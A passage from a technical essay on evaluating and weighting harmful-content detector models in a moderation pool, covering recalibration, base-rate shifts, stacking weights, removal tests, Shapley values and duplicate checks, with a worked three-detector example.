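Several corrections preserve the order of the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes *Platt scaling*, a logistic regression on the model's logits that learns a scale and a shift, and temperature scaling, the special case with no shift. The shift plays the same role as the intercept in logistic stacking. *Contextual calibration* estimates a guard's bias towards one verdict without labels. The operator gives the guard a meaningless input, such as "N/A" or an empty string, and adjusts its scores on real inputs to cancel any preference it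 shows (*UniGuard*). In tests reported in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, contextual calibration worked well for classifying prompts, while temperature scaling was more useful for responses.

### What recalibration cannot repair

An order-preserving map cannot separate items that have the same score. The reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* scored almost every item zero or one. When limited to flagging 1% of harmless items, it caught only about a tenth as many harmful items as it did without that limit.

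Recalibration does not remove redundancy either, since a recalibrated copy of A adds no information beyond A's. It also requires labels. If an operator with 200 labelled items sets aside half to fit the recalibration maps, the standard error of A's weight in a pool with B rises from about 0.07 to 0.10. Fitting the maps and the weights on the same items avoids this increase but favours whichever detector's map overfits most.

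A calibration map fitted at one base rate gives wrong probabilities at another. If only the mix of harmful and harmless items has changed, Bayes' theorem gives the corrected odds of harm as the original odds multiplied by the new base-rate odds and divided by the old ones. A calibrated probability of 0.9 on a balanced labelled set becomes 0.083 on a platform where 1% of items are harmful.

This correction can also reverse the weights. Suppose detector F assigns the true label a probability of 0.9 on harmful items and 0.6 on harmless ones, and detector G does the opposite. On a balanced set, stacking weights them equally. When 1% of items are harmful, stacking without the correction gives all the weight to G, which does better on harmless items. If the operator first corrects both detectors for the new base rate, stacking gives all the weight to F. Both detectors then assign the true label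 a probability close to 1 on harmless items, so their probabilities on the few harmful items determine the weights.

New kinds of content cause a different problem, because a detector may never have learned to recognise them. Hu found that ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items. Its policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which covers a much broader range. Calibration can also change with the source of the text. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Llama Guard had a calibration error of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar.

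The weights change with the content too. *Bridging Models and Modalities* (2026) stacks the same two models for two target populations, with weights of 1.00 and 0.00 for the first and 0.69 and 0.31 for the second. When the weights were allowed to vary between individuals in the first population, the model that had received zero weight averaged 0.21, and the log score improved slightly. A model with zero weight in ordinary stacking may therefore still be useful for some people or items.

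If only the proportions of familiar kinds of content change, an operator can reweight the labelled items, as with biased user reports. Yao and colleagues warn that these item weights can vary so much that a few items dominate the estimate. Reweighting also cannot help with content that is missing from the labelled set.

The weights are harder to interpret when users adapt to the detectors. Suppose A's removals lead users to switch to coded wording until 80% of the stream is coded, and refitting the stacking model then gives all the weight to B. An operator might retire A because its weight is zero, but explicit abuse may be rare because A is there, and it could return if A were retired. Putting all the weight on one detector is also risky if users are trying to evade it. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* gives the vulnerability of a single detector as its first reason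 for combining several.

### When a weight is informative

Stacking weights are the most reliable guide to individual detectors when the operator has calibrated every detector on separate data, the detectors have clearly different strengths, the labelled set is a large random sample of current content, and the posterior over the weights is narrow. If the detectors are also well separated, it is reasonable to read a weight of 0.4 as meaning that a detector gives the best probability on about 40% of items. A weight close to zero is good evidence that the linear pool does not need the detector.

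Some published weights are fairly stable. *Super Learner* (2026), a tutorial on stacking, refits the weights on five overlapping parts of one dataset. A penalised regression got between 0.694 and 0.819, a random forest got between 0.181 and 0.306, and a model that always predicts the average got zero every time. The regression had the largest weight in all five fits, so its lead was clearly not due to one particular split.

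Weights can also follow accuracy quite closely. *Regularized Meta-Learning for Improved Generalization* (2026) lists the models with the largest weights in a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Among the seven base models, the rankings by weight and by accuracy are the same except for one neighbouring pair. The penalty may help explain this, because it tends to spread weight across similar models, whereas stacking may give weight to only one of them.

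However, good predictions do not show that the weights are meaningful. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, BMA concentrated its weight on one candidate while stacking spread it over several, yet the two had matching log scores on new data. Someone reading the weights would have drawn very different conclusions about the candidates depending on which method was used.

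### More direct checks

An operator who wants to judge the detectors can measure accuracy and contribution directly. These are the results for the running example, with Shapley values defined below:

| Detector | Log score alone | Stacking weight | Loss in pooled log score if removed | Shapley value | Shapley value if A has a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.655 | 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.048 | 0.024 |
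| B | −0.655 | 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.048 | 0.059 |
| C | −0.545 | 0 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.074 |

#### Scores and error rates by category

The simplest check is each detector's own log score, before and after recalibration, and its miss and false-alarm rates for each category of content. A large gain from recalibration, as with C, suggests badly scaled probabilities rather than a poor ability to separate harmful from harmless content. The category rates come closest to showing which detector to trust on a given item, if the operator can tell which category the item belongs to.

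Estimating these rates takes many labels. With 100 harmful items in a category, a measured miss rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so ten categories would need 1,000 harmful items for even that precision. The rates also do not show whether two detectors miss the same items.

#### Removal

A removal test like the one on the stock-return models works only if the operator refits the weights. If the operator removes B and refits the weights on A and C, the pool scores −0.543, a loss of 0.032. If the operator instead gave all the weight to A because C had none in the original pool, the loss would appear to be 0.144.

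*Beyond forecast leaderboards* analyses how removing one model from an equal-weight average changes the squared error. A model's expected importance falls as its own error grows. It rises if the model's errors offset those of the other models, and if the other models' errors are similar to one another. In forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts for one week of December 2021, the least accurate of nine models was the most important, because it was the only one that predicted too many deaths.

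In a larger comparison of ten models, there were five whose individual removal improved the average forecast. This can happen because an equal-weight average gives a bad model as much weight as a good one. Stacking can give a bad detector zero weight, so removing it and refitting the weights never raises the score on the labelled set, though it may raise the score on new items.

Removal tests fail when detectors duplicate one another. If detector A has an exact copy, removing either one does not reduce the stack's performance, so an operator might discard both. Removing groups of related detectors together, such as all those with the same base model, avoids this mistake.

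*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) tests every combination of two or more from four harmful-content classifiers, each built on a different language model. The best combination used three of them and had an F1 score of 87.7%, against 86.7% for the best single classifier. Adding the fourth did not help. Pairs from different model families tended to do better than pairs from the same family. Because the gain was only one percentage point, an operator would need a large test set to rank the classifiers' contributions.

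#### Shapley values

The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, averages a detector's contribution over every set of other detectors that it could join. Let v(S) be the log score of the best pool of the detectors in set S, and let s be the number of detectors in S. Detector k's value is

φ_k = Σ_S [s! (K − s − 1)! / K!] × [v(S with k) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain k. This is the average gain when the detectors join the pool one at a time in random order. For the empty set, an operator can use the score from always predicting the base rate, which is −0.693 in the running example. Forecasters of death counts have no such obvious starting point, and *Beyond forecast leaderboards* leaves the empty set out.

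C raises the score by 0.148 if it joins first, by 0.112 if it joins second, after either A or B, and by nothing if it joins last. Each position is equally likely, so C's Shapley value is the average, 0.087, the highest of the three detectors. Its removal loss is zero because removal loss measures only the gain from joining last. Removal loss is the relevant figure if the operator is sure to keep both A and B, but if either could be withdrawn, the Shapley value reflects C's usefulness as a replacement.

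Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2021), in *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games*, apply the idea to the votes of binary classifiers. For each item, a set of classifiers scores 1 if its combined weight on the true label reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A classifier's value is the chance that it casts the deciding vote when the classifiers join in random order. They also define a second game for wrong decisions and find that complex classifiers often contribute heavily to both right and wrong decisions, which a single total would not show.

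Identical detectors get equal Shapley values, but copies still distort the values. When A has a copy, A and the copy each get 0.024, B rises to 0.059 and C falls to 0.074. B now looks more than twice as valuable as A, although A and B are equally good. The number of pools to fit also doubles with each added detector, from 1,024 for ten detectors to about a million for twenty. For voting games, Rozemberczki and Sarkar use an approximation whose running time grows only with the square of the number of classifiers. *modelimportance* provides software for removal tests and Shapley values, and can score probabilities for categories with the log score.

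#### Resampled weights

Refitting the weights on bootstrap samples of the labelled set shows how much they depend on which items the operator happened to label. *Super Learner* similarly compares the weights across five folds. Any two of the training sets share three quarters of their items, so the weights vary less than they would between independent labelled sets. Neither method reveals biased labels or future changes in content.

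A weight can be stable under resampling and still depend on a trivial difference in a detector's probabilities. In the running example, resampling changes only the proportion of explicit items, and C scores worse than the best pool of A and B for any proportion between 25% and 75%. C therefore gets zero weight in practically every bootstrap sample. Yet C would get all the weight if it gave the true label a probability of 0.61 instead of 0.58. The operator can check for this fragility by refitting the weights after small changes to each detector's temperature.

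#### Adding a duplicate

The last check is to add a copy of one detector and refit. In the running example, after ten labelled items, copying A lowers C's BMA weight from 0.6 to 0.5. Under stacking, A and its copy should together keep the weight A had alone. If the other weights change, either the labels barely determine them or the software has not found the best pool.

A user in the *LOO Visualization / Stacking* thread ran into this problem while stacking six models of a yes/no outcome with 110,000 observations. Adding a seventh model, which got a weight of zero, cut one model's weight from 0.30 to 0.10 and raised another's from 0 to 0.13. Vehtari suspected either a bug or weakly determined weights combined with an unstable search. The weights were not safe to interpret even with that many observations.

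Passing the duplicate test does not rule out near-copies among the original detectors. To find them, the operator has to compare the detectors' scores item by item, separately for harmful and harmless content.
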